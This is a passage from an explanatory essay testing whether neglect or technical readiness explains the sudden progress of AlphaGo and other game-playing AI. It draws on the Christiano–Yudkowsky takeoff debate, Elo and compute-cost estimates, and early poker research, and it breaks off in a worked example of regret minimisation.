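# When well-funded industrial teams enter small research fields: Go, poker, StarCraft, protein folding and frontier AI

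## The claim that neglect explains sudden progress, and how to test it

During the second half of the 2010s, computer programs overtook the best human players of Go, beat strong professionals at StarCraft II and began to predict the shapes of proteins much more accurately than earlier software had. The best known of these programs came from DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. Some AI forecasters have since concluded that AI can surpass human ability with little warning. Others think the fields were so small that almost any well-funded team would have advanced them quickly, and that the speed is weak evidence about progress in fields where thousands of people already work.

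Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), argued for the second reading in a September 2021 online exchange with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Christiano wrote that Go could advance quickly because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". An individual programmer could set the record for the strongest Go program. Then DeepMind, an industrial laboratory, began working on Go, and in May 2017 its system AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player in the world. Christiano estimated that the best of DeepMind's Go systems was perhaps ten years ahead of trend, but he doubted that a similar jump would happen in machine translation, image recognition or self-driving cars, where many people had worked for years and progress looked to him like a long slog.

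Christiano's argument is roughly that when few people have worked on a problem, many easy improvements remain untried, and a well-funded newcomer can make many of them at once. As the field grows into an industry, people use up the easy gains and each new idea becomes one small contribution among many, so overall progress becomes more or less predictable. Problems that would earn a lot of money also tend to attract many people early, so neglected problems are mostly ones where a jump in progress has little effect on the wider world. Christiano was describing what usually happens, and he allowed for exceptions.

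Some invented numbers show how the mechanism works. Suppose that performance rises by a fixed step each time the total effort ever spent on a problem doubles, and that one programmer has worked on it for ten years. Two more years alone bring the total from 10 person-years to 12, about a quarter of a doubling. If a team of 20 spends those two years on the problem instead, the total goes from 10 to 50, or 2.3 doublings, and progress runs about nine times as fast. Now put the same team into a field with 2,000 person-years behind it and 200 people at work. The two-year gain goes from 0.26 doublings to 0.29, and nobody notices. The curve of performance against effort is equally smooth in both fields. Only the curve against the calendar has a jump in it. (The doubling rule is an assumption, but Christiano thought that most reasonable forms of the relation would give roughly the right answer for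 Go.)

Yudkowsky thinks that technology often does not behave this way. Many devices do nothing useful until the last piece is in place. A nuclear pile just short of criticality, for example, is built almost the same way as one just past it but produces far less output. He argued that AlphaGo added little new technique to what AI researchers already had, yet broke the trend in playing strength. He also distrusts explanations made after the fact. He recalls no one in the field predicting, a year before AlphaGo, that AI would beat the professionals next, and he thinks people can nearly always find a curve on which a past surprise looks orderly. He granted that in 2015 he could not have named Go as the trend that would break, which shows why the two men found it so hard to agree on a bet.

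An exchange in November 2021 came close to testing the claim. Yudkowsky suggested that Christiano's view was refuted by EfficientZero, a system that learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play, since DeepMind had put substantial effort into a closely related system called MuZero. Christiano answered that people had worked on this particular benchmark for only about two years, that nobody had tuned MuZero for such short training, and that the previous record belonged to a much smaller academic group. He added that if DeepMind had tried about as hard as EfficientZero's makers to learn from few frames, and failed, he might have given a newcomer only a 10 to 20 percent chance of large progress. The neglect claim therefore makes some results unlikely, though in this case Christiano checked the level of effort only after the result was in. Yudkowsky replied that if people left this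 frontier alone for two years, they may also leave alone the one that leads to far more powerful AI.

### Where a field ends

A critic of the published exchange pointed out a problem for every case of this kind: whether a field is crowded depends on where one draws its boundary. Few people were building heavier-than-air machines when the Wright brothers began, but many were working on flight as a whole, including balloons and airships. A start-up that beats a large company can count as the only firm working on its exact problem, or as one of thousands in software. If the boundary is narrow enough, any breakthrough counts as coming from a neglected field, since hardly anyone works on a new method before it has shown results.

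Christiano's reply sets a field's boundary by its goal. He would be surprised if an uncrowded method suddenly overtook the best existing one on a task people care a lot about, even if the task is defined as broadly as making money. He said new methods usually start out worse than the old ones. In small areas nobody pays attention until the new method wins, but in large areas people notice it earlier and invest heavily well before it overtakes the old one, so observers get data in advance. He allowed one exception for a private project that puts in something like 20 person-years of work before its first public announcement, which outsiders would not see coming.

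This answers the objection as far as it can be answered, provided that the investigator fixes the task before looking at the outcome. For Go, the task is to win games against strong players, and everyone who tried to write a winning program belongs to the field, whatever method they used. This does not answer the same critic's second point, that crowding may be a result of smooth progress as well as a cause of it. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements will attract many people, while a field that offers a few large and difficult ones will stay small. Small fields and sudden jumps would then be linked even if money had no effect on the size of the jumps.

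Picking examples will not settle the dispute either, because each side has its own. Scott Alexander's outside summary, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022), lists Bitcoin, nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo and DeepMind's protein program AlphaFold as Yudkowsky's favourites, and chess engines, ships, computers and the growth of the world economy as Christiano's. Alexander accepts that AlphaGo was a discontinuous improvement on earlier Go programs. He also illustrates Christiano's view with a company that makes excellent products for years without a sales department, then opens one and goes from almost no sales to millions. The company's abilities seem to have grown suddenly, but only because somebody finally did the obvious thing.

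### What neglect and readiness each predict

The rival to the *neglect explanation* is the *readiness explanation*, that a jump came because methods, hardware or data had just become good enough, regardless of who used them. This claim is narrower than Yudkowsky's. Someone can believe that AlphaGo wasn't possible until the right kind of neural network existed and still expect most technology to improve gradually.

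The first difference between the two explanations is the timing they predict. If neglect was the obstacle, people and money should increase sharply shortly before performance does, and progress should speed up when a company-funded, full-time project begins (an *industrial entry*). If readiness was the obstacle, progress should speed up after a new method or a new generation of chips appears, including in groups whose budgets stayed flat. Timing alone is weak evidence because companies choose when to enter. A laboratory that sees a method work on images will try it on board games the following year, so the money and the method arrive together.

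The progress of small teams is better evidence. If the readiness explanation is right, several of them should be close to the same result at about the same time as the large team, whereas if the neglect explanation is right, they should stay well behind until somebody funds them. This test has to separate first results from replications. A group that repeats a feat two years later knows that it is possible and roughly how to do it, and has cheaper hardware, so its small budget is weak evidence of what the first team needed.

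Where a field had a large budget earlier, the results of that spending may be the best evidence. If lack of money was holding the field back, a big programme ten years before should have produced much of the jump. If such a programme spent heavily and made no progress, that supports the view that the field wasn't ready yet. A defender of the neglect explanation can still answer that the money went to the wrong people or to a different goal, and sometimes that will be true.

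Both explanations can hold at once, because progress may require both a method and someone to pay for the engineering. In that case, it makes little sense to ask what percentage of the jump each one caused, just as it makes little sense to ask what percentage of a rectangle's area comes from its length. Two narrower questions still have answers, at least in principle: what the same money would have bought five years earlier, and what the same methods would have achieved without the money.

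### Ratings, networks, search and self-play

A few technical ideas come up in nearly every case. An *Elo rating* is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two players predicts how often each wins. In the usual form, player A's expected score against player B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

A lead of 200 Elo points means winning about 76 percent of the time, and a lead of 400 about 91 percent. Human chess ratings run from around 800 for a beginner to a record of 2882. Ratings for systems far above human level are somewhat suspect because these systems mostly play one another. Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about most other things, but both doubted Elo figures in that range.

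A *neural network* is a program made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the network's outputs fit the examples. A network for Go takes in a board position and can return a list of promising moves or an estimate of who will win.

In *tree search*, the older of the two main techniques in game-playing AI, a program tries a move, then each reply, then each answer to that reply, as far as time allows, and then judges the positions it has reached. Go has far more legal moves per turn than chess, so the tree grows too fast for brute force. A Go program needs a way to ignore most branches and to judge unfinished games, and a trained network can provide both.

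In *self-play*, a system learns from games against copies or earlier versions of itself. Each game yields new training examples, so a team can turn *compute*, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, directly into data. Games suit this well because the rules determine who won, whereas the shape of a protein has to be measured by experiment.

### How long the crossing took

Whether progress was fast depends a good deal on the point from which it is measured. The *human range* is the span of skill from a beginner to the best human, and a *traversal* is the passage of AI systems through it. AI Impacts, a research group that collects historical evidence about technological change, estimated traversal times for several games. The figures for Go come from Grace (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*; those for chess from AI Impacts (2020), *Time for AI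 to cross the human performance range in chess*; and those for StarCraft from Korzekwa (2020), *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*.

| Game | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957: a program with a rating of about 800 | 2006: a program with a rating of 2902, above any human's | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987: programs better than beginners | 2017: AlphaGo and its successor | over 30 |
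| StarCraft | 1998: bots that could beat a new player | 2018: AlphaStar beats a strong professional | about 21 |

None of these crossings was quick. The times get shorter down the table, but this is weak support for Yudkowsky's 2021 prediction that the time from "just able to do it" to "better than any human" would keep getting shorter, with Go faster than chess. Grace could date beginner-level Go only to "before 1987", and the first Go program dates from 1968. If that program already played at beginner level, the crossing took 49 years, the same as chess.

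The end points are as hard to settle as the starts. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, but AI Impacts does not count that as superhuman play, since winning one match does not establish a higher rating. Counting it would give 40 years for chess. For Go, Grace relies on a small inference. A version that DeepMind revealed in October 2017 beat the May version in 89 games out of 100, a lead of about 360 Elo points. It would therefore have been the favourite against the top human even if the May version could beat him only slightly more than 11 percent of the time.

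The StarCraft row is the weakest. Korzekwa gives the end point as "high professional human level" in his summary but labels the same interval "beginner to superhuman" in his table. AlphaStar's opponent, MaNa, had apparently finished 13th in that year's professional standings, which fits the summary better than the table. The comparison also spans two different games, because the bots of 1998 played the original StarCraft and AlphaStar played StarCraft II. The start date comes from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs.

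How sudden the progress in computer Go looks depends on the starting point. Christiano estimated that the best programs of 2012 played at 4 to 5 amateur dan, the level of a strong club player, though Yudkowsky doubted that rating. Five years later, a program beat the world's top-ranked player. Both "more than three decades" and "about five years" are therefore accurate descriptions of how long computer Go took. People who call AlphaGo sudden usually have the five-year period in mind.

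Another measure, the *lead over trend*, is the number of years by which a result came earlier than the previous rate of progress implied. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* measures jumps this way and finds that jumps of more than about ten years are rare across all technologies, with around five verified examples. It also identifies a jump of a bit over five years in the record of chess programs in 2007. This counts against a strict form of the neglect explanation, because programmers had worked on chess for half a century and Christiano uses it as an example of smooth progress. For AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned several board games with one method, AI Impacts left open whether anyone had previously put effort into playing many games with a single system. If nobody had, a large jump in that ability would tell us little about what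 to expect elsewhere.

### Counting people and money

Testing for neglect requires knowing how much effort a field received before and after the industrial team entered, and hardly anyone publishes that. The usual substitute is the author list on the main paper, which doesn't show how many hours each person worked. Twenty authors over two years could mean 40 person-years if everyone worked full time, or 10 if they averaged a quarter of their time. The list also often includes senior managers and may omit engineers who built the shared software. It is therefore enough to distinguish a lone programmer from a laboratory of twenty, but not to reliably distinguish twenty people from forty.

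The common way to estimate the cost of compute is to multiply chip-hours by a rental price. A run on 1,000 chips for ten days uses 240,000 chip-hours, which cost $480,000 at an assumed $2 per hour. The estimate depends on which year's price is used, and a company that owns its chips pays less than a customer who rents them. The price of chips can also be far above the cost of making them. Christiano guessed in 2021 that Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, charged about ten times its production cost. Papers also tend to describe the final training run and leave out the failed ones. The method gives a reasonable estimate of what an outsider would have had to pay to repeat the final run, but it probably understates the computing the whole project used.

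Company accounts come closest to showing what was actually spent, and DeepMind's are unusually useful because British law requires the company to file them each year. Its staff costs were about £105 million in 2016, the year AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, then roughly £200 million in 2017, £398 million in 2018 and £468 million in 2019, for a total of a little under £1.2 billion. That total covers everyone the company employed, on Go, StarCraft, proteins, health care and much other research, so the payroll of any single project must have been lower, and in most cases much lower. This ceiling rules out the larger figures people sometimes give for one system by quoting the whole company's loss, which was about £470 million in 2018.

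The ceiling is more reliable for salaries than for compute, because Google owned the data centres and what a parent company charges its subsidiary need not match the market price. DeepMind's income also depended on internal prices. Its revenue rose from about £266 million in 2019 to £826 million in 2020, and it reported its first profit, of about £44 million, although it sold almost nothing to the public. The money came from other parts of Google's parent company, Alphabet. The profit therefore mainly reflects how much one part of Alphabet chose to pay another, and doesn't show that the research had begun to cover its costs.

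## Go: from one-person programs to AlphaGo

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and the one who surrounds more territory wins. Amateur ranks rise from about 30 kyu for a beginner to 1 kyu, then from 1 dan to 7 dan. Professionals have a separate scale from 1 to 9 dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, and before 2015 this handicap was the usual measure of how far programs were behind professionals.

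In 1998, Go programs were far behind strong human players. Martin Müller, a 5-dan amateur, beat the program Many Faces of Go despite giving it a 29-stone handicap, according to computer-go.info, a site that lists matches between people and programs. From the 1980s until about 2000, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan offered a prize worth over $1 million for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* records that programs won only the smaller prizes, for handicaps of 11 stones or more. The field stayed small because a prize like this didn't pay anyone's salary in the meantime.

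The main obstacle for Go programs was judging who was ahead in an unfinished game. A chess program can add up the values of the pieces, but the worth of a Go stone depends on which groups will survive, perhaps a hundred moves later. Go also offers more than 250 moves at a typical turn, compared with about 40 in chess, according to *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a pre-AlphaGo IEEE Spectrum article by three games researchers from the University of Alberta.

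### Monte Carlo search and the programs that used it

In 2006 two researchers, Kocsis and Szepesvári, published a method now known as *Monte Carlo tree search*, which avoids the problem of judging positions. The program follows a promising line of moves to the edge of what it has explored, plays random moves from there until the game ends, and records who won. It passes the result back along the line and adds one new position to its tree. After many thousands of repetitions, random games starting with one move may have ended in a win 73 percent of the time and those starting with another only 54 percent, so the program favors the first. Older Go programs had gained little from faster processors. The British Go Association credits the new method with changing that, since more computing power meant more random games and better statistics.

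| Program | Builder | Hardware | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoGo | a French research team | 800 nodes with 4 cores each (2008) | beat an 8-dan professional with nine stones |
| Crazy Stone | Rémi Coulom | one 8-core computer (2008) | beat a 4-dan professional with eight stones, then with seven |
| Zen | Yoji Ojima | four PCs with 22 cores in total (2012) | beat a 9-dan professional with five stones, then with four |
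| darkforest | two researchers at Facebook | up to 64 graphics chips (2016) | 5 dan on the online server KGS |

Go researchers had a large computer at least once before AlphaGo, when MoGo ran on 3,200 cores, 400 times as many as Crazy Stone. Yet the professional who lost to MoGo rated it at only 2 to 3 amateur dan, and a month later Crazy Stone won with one fewer handicap stone, though against a weaker professional. The supercomputer therefore added little visible strength with the methods of 2008.

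Progress then slowed. Zen won with a four-stone handicap in 2012, but in March 2015 Crazy Stone still lost to a top professional with a three-stone handicap. (The British Go Association counts a 2013 win with three stones as a win over a top professional, but computer-go.info gives only an online rank for the loser.) Crazy Stone in 2014 and Zen in 2015 each played a 6-dan German amateur without a handicap, and each lost three of four games. That 25 percent score implies a gap of about 190 Elo points, which fits a level of roughly 5 amateur dan, though eight games is a small sample.

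### Neural networks reach Go

In late 2014 and early 2015, two groups, one at DeepMind and one at the University of Edinburgh, showed that a neural network could learn to predict the moves of strong players. A University of Alberta course timeline describes their work as independent. DeepMind's network predicted the next human move 55 percent of the time. The Edinburgh network, playing without search, reached an estimated 4 to 5 kyu.

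Facebook's darkforest quickly improved on this. Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu had been its main developers since May 2015, according to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017). Their paper *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (2015) describes a 12-layer network that learned to predict the next three moves rather than only the next one. Training took about two weeks on four graphics chips (GPUs) in a single machine. The network alone held a rank of 3 dan on KGS, and with tree search it held 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone.

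Two people had thus matched the best existing programs within about eight months. This could support the neglect explanation, since so few people caught up with the whole field, or the readiness explanation, since the gain came right after a new method appeared. Zen was also improving, and an experimental version that reportedly used neural networks briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016.

Few large companies had shown interest before. Anders Kierulf, who wrote the program SmartGo, tried and failed to persuade Microsoft to start a Go project before he left the company in 1999. In *Go at Facebook*, Kierulf (2015) thought that Zen and Crazy Stone were safe as long as Facebook and Google looked for general solutions to general problems. He wrote that "it will get interesting" once they decided to beat the strongest humans and to work on Go specifically. He published this on 25 November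 2015, seven weeks after AlphaGo had beaten the European champion Fan Hui by five games to none in a match that DeepMind was still keeping secret.

### How AlphaGo chose a move

Miles Brundage counted 15 to 20 people on DeepMind's Go team in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an analysis published the day before AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol in March 2016. That was far more than any earlier Go program had, and closer to the scale of IBM's Deep Blue. Several team members, including David Silver and Aja Huang, already knew computer Go well.

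Training had three stages, which the neuroscientist Christof Koch describes in Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*:

1. A *policy network* of 13 layers studied 30 million positions from 160,000 human games. For each position it gave every legal move a probability, and training raised the probability of the move that the human had played.
2. The network played games against itself, and training strengthened the choices that led to wins.
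3. A second network, the *value network*, studied 30 million positions from such self-play games and learned to estimate the chance of winning from each.

During a game, AlphaGo combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the tree, the search followed the move with the highest sum

Q + U, where U is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result after that move, P is the probability the policy network gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. Suppose two moves have equal average results, but the policy network gives one a probability of 0.40 and the other 0.05. The search tries the first move first. After eight visits, its bonus has fallen to 0.40 / 9, or about 0.044, which is below the 0.05 of the untried move, so the search tries the second move. AlphaGo therefore spent most of its time on moves a strong human would consider,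 without ruling out the rest.

When the search reached a new position, AlphaGo evaluated it by estimating the chance of winning with the value network and by playing the game out with a much simpler, faster move-picker. It combined the two results and passed them back up the tree, updating Q and N for every move on the path. When time ran out, it played the move it had visited most often. DeepMind's team found that the network from the first stage guided this search better than the one improved by self-play, probably because its move choices were more varied. The improved network was useful mainly for generating the games that trained the value network.

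The two networks made the search very selective. Deep Blue examined about 200 million chess positions a second, while AlphaGo examined about 60,000 Go positions. Koch saw no new insight in the design, only known techniques joined by excellent engineering. That seems a little harsh given the value network. Other programs already used move prediction and Monte Carlo search, but darkforest and its rivals still judged positions by playing them out. When Huang announced on the computer-Go mailing list that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, one respondent singled out the idea of training a value network and the "surprising power of the cloud".

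### What the machines added

DeepMind's January 2016 *Nature* paper on AlphaGo allows a rough test of how much the cloud mattered. DeepMind ran the same program on different numbers of CPUs and GPUs, with two seconds per move, and measured its Elo rating each time.

| CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1 | 2,181 |
| 48 | 2 | 2,738 |
| 48 | 4 | 2,850 |
| 48 | 8 | 2,890 |
| 428 | 64 | 2,937 |
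| 764 | 112 | 3,079 |
| 1,202 | 176 | 3,140 |
| 1,920 | 280 | 3,168 |

The configuration with 176 GPUs is the one that played Fan Hui. (Computer-go.info lists 48 GPUs for that match, but DeepMind's later paper also gives 176.)

Brundage took the table as evidence that DeepMind had made some progress at equal hardware, but much less than the published comparison suggested. He could find no rival program then using more than about 36 CPUs, while the largest AlphaGo used 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. He judged that the smallest AlphaGo was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and possibly no stronger than the newest version of Zen. Additional hardware alone raised AlphaGo from that amateur level to professional strength.

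Koch reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the additional machines helped only marginally. They disagree because Brundage compares the full cluster with a single GPU, a gain of 987 points, while Koch compares it with the eight-GPU machine, a gain of only 278 points for 35 times as many GPUs and 40 times as many CPUs.

Koch's starting point seems better for judging the method. Adding a second GPU raised the rating by 557 points, which suggests that with a single GPU the search spent much of its time waiting for the networks. The single-GPU rating therefore reflects the badly balanced hardware as much as AlphaGo's design. A university laboratory could also have afforded a computer with eight GPUs. On such a machine, AlphaGo lost only one of about 500 games against other programs, including Zen and Crazy Stone.

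The comparison with darkforest also suggests that the hardware used during play doesn't explain AlphaGo's strength. Brundage put darkforest's largest version at 64 GPUs, eight times as many as the single-machine AlphaGo had, yet it was only about level with Zen. DeepMind also had little advantage in the human games it could learn from, though Brundage thought such an advantage might explain part of the result. Tian and Zhu trained darkforest on a public collection of about 170,000 games from KGS. The remaining explanations are the value network, better engineering and more computing during training, all of which are easier to get with a team of 15 to 20 people and the backing of a large company. The table covers only the machines AlphaGo used to play, so it can't show how much the training mattered.

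Brundage also wanted to see how Crazy Stone or Zen would perform on a cluster as large as AlphaGo's. MoGo's supercomputer games are the closest thing to that experiment, and they suggest that the older programs would have gained less. But MoGo played those games in 2008, on older chips and without GPUs, so its hardware was far from equal to AlphaGo's.

For the match against Lee Sedol, DeepMind moved AlphaGo to 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks and announced only two months later. Press reports at the time instead gave figures of 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs, which people still repeat. AlphaGo won four games to one. Nobody outside Google could buy TPUs, so they were DeepMind's clearest material advantage over the small teams.

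### AlphaGo Zero and the price of its training

The next large gain came with a program that used fewer chips to play. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (October 2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and 15 colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned from the rules alone, without human games. It began with random moves and used one network both to suggest moves and to judge positions, so it needed no playouts to the end of the game. In each position of a self-play game, the tree search produced better move probabilities than the network had proposed. Training then adjusted the network to bring its predictions closer to those probabilities and to the actual winner of the game. The next round of games started from the improved network.

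AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in a first training run of about three days. It then won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 TPUs to its opponent's 48. A second run, with a larger network, lasted about 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program reached a rating of 5,185, compared with 3,739 for the Lee Sedol version. Without search, its network had a rating of 3,055, only 89 points below the program that had beaten Fan Hui on 176 GPUs.

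The gain of 1,446 points came on a twelfth of the chips, so more playing hardware can't explain it. Silver and colleagues traced part of the gain to the design of the network. Replacing the old layers with *residual* ones, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input, raised playing strength by over 600 points. Merging the two networks added roughly another 600. Residual networks came from image recognition, a crowded field, where they were setting records by the end of 2015. Tian and Zhu also tried them in darkforest and found that training converged faster. So at least one of the two big improvements was available to anyone who followed image research, which supports the readiness explanation for this part of the gain.

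The training did need a lot of hardware. A widely repeated outside estimate puts the computing cost of the 40-day run at about $35 million, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. If an average game lasts 200 moves, 29 million games contain 5.8 billion moves. DeepMind gives 0.4 seconds of thinking per move for the smaller network, and the larger one had twice as many blocks, so 0.8 seconds is a reasonable guess. That makes about 1.3 million machine-hours. If each machine held four TPUs and each TPU cost $6.50 an hour, Google's rental price in early 2018, the total is about $34 million.

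The price is the weak point of this estimate, because the $6.50 paid for a board with four chips, not a single chip. If the four TPUs in the paper were single chips, the cost falls to about $8 million. If the larger network also needed only 0.4 seconds per move, it falls to about $4 million. The number of machines looks about right, since the same arithmetic implies that about 6,000 TPUs worked at once during the three-day run, and DeepMind later reported using 5,000 to generate games for AlphaZero.

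The run that went furthest beyond human level cost an estimated $4 million to $34 million. The three-day run, which was enough to beat the version of AlphaGo that played Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, cost an estimated $0.7 million to $2.8 million. The $25 million sometimes quoted for the hardware of a single AlphaGo Zero system would fit the training fleet if 5,000 chips cost $5,000 each, but it can't refer to the machine that played the matches, which had only four TPUs. Salaries were probably on a similar scale, since employing 17 people for one year at an assumed $400,000 each would cost $6.8 million.

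### How far ahead of trend

In the 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated DeepMind's lead from AlphaGo Zero's rating and revised the calculation several times. He first counted in stones. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015, and he put DeepMind's best system 7 to 10 stones ahead of that trend. He attributed about three of these stones to extra computing and settled on a lead of around six years.

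He then repeated the calculation in Elo points. Programs had earlier improved by about 200 points a year, and by DeepMind's ratings, its best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took five, which put progress 11 years ahead of the trend. He subtracted at least two years for the more powerful hardware used during play, and something more because ratings from self-play exaggerate differences at the top. This left 7 to 9 years. His final guess was about 10, and he did not explain why it was higher.

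The same method gives a lead for each version of AlphaGo. A gap of 3,200 points between AlphaGo Zero and the programs of 2012 puts those programs at about 1,985. In the table below, each 200 points above that level equals one year of normal progress. None of the leads includes Christiano's corrections.

| Version | Year | Elo rating | Years of normal progress since 2012 | Lead over trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
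| Beat Fan Hui | 2015 | 3,144 | 5.8 | about 3 years |
| Beat Lee Sedol | 2016 | 3,739 | 8.8 | about 5 years |
| AlphaGo Master, beat Ke Jie | 2017 | 4,858 | 14.4 | about 9 years |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2017 | 5,185 | 16 | 11 years |

Most of the lead therefore appeared after AlphaGo beat its first professional. The version that surprised the Go world in January 2016 was only about three years early, partly because it ran on a cluster. The rest of the lead came over the next two years, as a full-time team kept improving a program that already worked. This fits Christiano's account of many easy gains better than the idea that a single missing piece suddenly made everything work.

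The result depends heavily on the assumed trend. At 150 points a year, AlphaGo Zero would be 16 years ahead, and at 250, about 8. The slowdown between 2012 and 2015 supports the lower rate and therefore a longer lead.

Yudkowsky distrusted measuring progress in stones. He asked what the history of chess programs would look like if measured in pawn handicaps, and whether the small differences between professional ranks were also small in Elo terms. He considered Elo the obvious measure and worried that somebody had searched in hindsight for a unit that made AlphaGo look predictable. Going from 5-dan amateur to 9-dan professional in four years still seemed to him a huge leap. Christiano replied that he was using "stone" only as a name for a fixed Elo difference, about 230 points, and that he relied on a graph of past progress made before AlphaGo.

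DeepMind's figures give Yudkowsky's suspicion some support. The company said the version that beat Lee Sedol could give the Fan Hui version a three-stone handicap, and that AlphaGo Master was another three stones stronger. The first three stones correspond to 595 Elo points, or about 200 each, and the next three to 1,119 points, or about 370 each. Real handicap stones are worth more Elo points at the top levels of play, so a graph in stones makes the late progress look smaller than a graph in Elo does. Inflated self-play ratings could also account for part of the rise in Elo points per stone. Christiano's estimate rose from about five or six years to about ten only when he switched to Elo.

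### What people had forecast

After the Fan Hui match, DeepMind and many journalists said that experts had expected to wait another decade. The best-known source was Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and guessed about ten years in a 2014 article in *Wired*. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey behind the claim and collected forecasts of an earlier date. Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in computer Go in 2011 and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a form of poker, told Brundage in 2015 that it would take five years at most. Jonathan Schaeffer, one of the Alberta researchers, had once thought it would not happen in his lifetime, but before AlphaGo he told IEEE Spectrum that he now thought it could plausibly happen soon.

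If the match against Lee Sedol marks the crossing, Yamashita's forecast was only a year early, which makes it the most accurate. Some of that accuracy was luck. Brundage pointed out that the trend slowed after 2011 and that a new calculation in 2015 would have given a later date. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year, the small programs would have reached a rating of 3,500, roughly where Brundage placed Lee Sedol, in about 2020. By that measure, Yamashita's forecast for the small programs was five years too early, and Coulom's forecast of 2024 was four years too late. Coulom's forecast was reasonable for a field in which one or two people wrote each program, but he did not foresee that Google would enter it.

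Some people did consider that possibility. Alex Champandard, a game AI specialist, recalled a meeting of experts about a year before the Fan Hui result was announced, where most agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. Brundage reported this only after the result, and the experts gave no date or estimate of how large the effect would be. Still, the meeting and Kierulf's blog post are among the few cases in which someone stated the neglect explanation for Go before the result was known.

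## Poker: superhuman play from university groups

University groups built the first programs that beat professional poker players, so poker is a useful test of the neglect explanation. If that explanation is right, progress should have been slow until a company entered the field.

In poker, as in the board game Stratego, each player sees only part of the position. In Texas hold'em, each player holds two private cards, and five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. Most research has used the two-player game, called *heads-up*. In *limit* poker, the rules fix the size of each bet, and there are about 3 × 10^14 decision points. In *no-limit* poker, a player can bet any amount up to all their chips, and the number rises to around 10^160, similar to Go.

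Researchers measure results in thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/g), where the big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand. Professionals consider 50 mbb/g a good margin. A player who folds every hand loses 750 mbb/g.

### The Alberta and Carnegie Mellon groups

*Poker Perfection* (Schaeffer, 2015) dates the start of poker research at the University of Alberta to 1995. Two years later Daphne Koller and Avi Pfeffer, who worked on methods for solving such games, wrote of solving full-scale poker that "it is unlikely that we will ever be able to do so". In 2003 seven Alberta researchers published the first competitive poker program based on game theory.

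The Annual Computer Poker Competition began in 2006, and its entry lists show roughly how many people worked in the field. *The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition*, by Littman and Zinkevich, lists 18 people in five teams: 11 from Alberta, three from Monash University in Australia, two from Carnegie Mellon University, and two people who entered alone. Alberta's program won both tournaments, and Teppo Salonen, one of the two solo entrants, came second in both. For 2007, AAAI, the association of AI researchers that hosted the event, announced 28 teams from 10 countries. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* lists 12 people for Alberta and three for Carnegie Mellon.

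Lone programmers could still win. The University of Alberta's published results (2010) list Marv Andersen and David Lin, both without an institution, as the winners of the two heads-up limit divisions. The census also omits anyone quietly running a program for profit on gambling sites.

Alberta had 11 or 12 people, not many fewer than the 15 to 20 on AlphaGo's team, although neither entry lists nor author lists show hours worked. Public bodies, including Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council, the US National Science Foundation and the US Army Research Office, paid for most of the research. The papers' acknowledgements list grants without amounts, so headcounts and computing are the best available measures of effort.

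### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Strong poker programs are designed to approximate a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In a two-player game where one side wins what the other loses, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy cannot lose on average, as long as the players take turns in the better seat. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much more it loses per hand, on average, than an equilibrium strategy when each faces the opponent best able to beat it.

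In 2007, Alberta researchers introduced *counterfactual regret minimisation* (CFR), which finds approximate equilibria through self-play. The *regret* for a move is the amount the player would have won by choosing it, minus the amount the player actually won, added up over all rounds so far. In the next round, the program chooses among the moves with positive regret, each with a probability proportional to its regret. If no move has positive regret, it chooses at random.

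Here are three rounds of rock-paper-scissors (R, P, S), with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss.

| Round | Program | Opponent | Regret added (R, P, S) | Total regret (R, P, S) | Next probabilities (R, P, S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | rock | paper | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 |
| 2 | scissors | rock | 1, 2, 0 | 1, 3, 2 | 1/6, 1/2, 1/3 |
| 3 | paper | scissors | 2, 0, 1 | 3, 3, 3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

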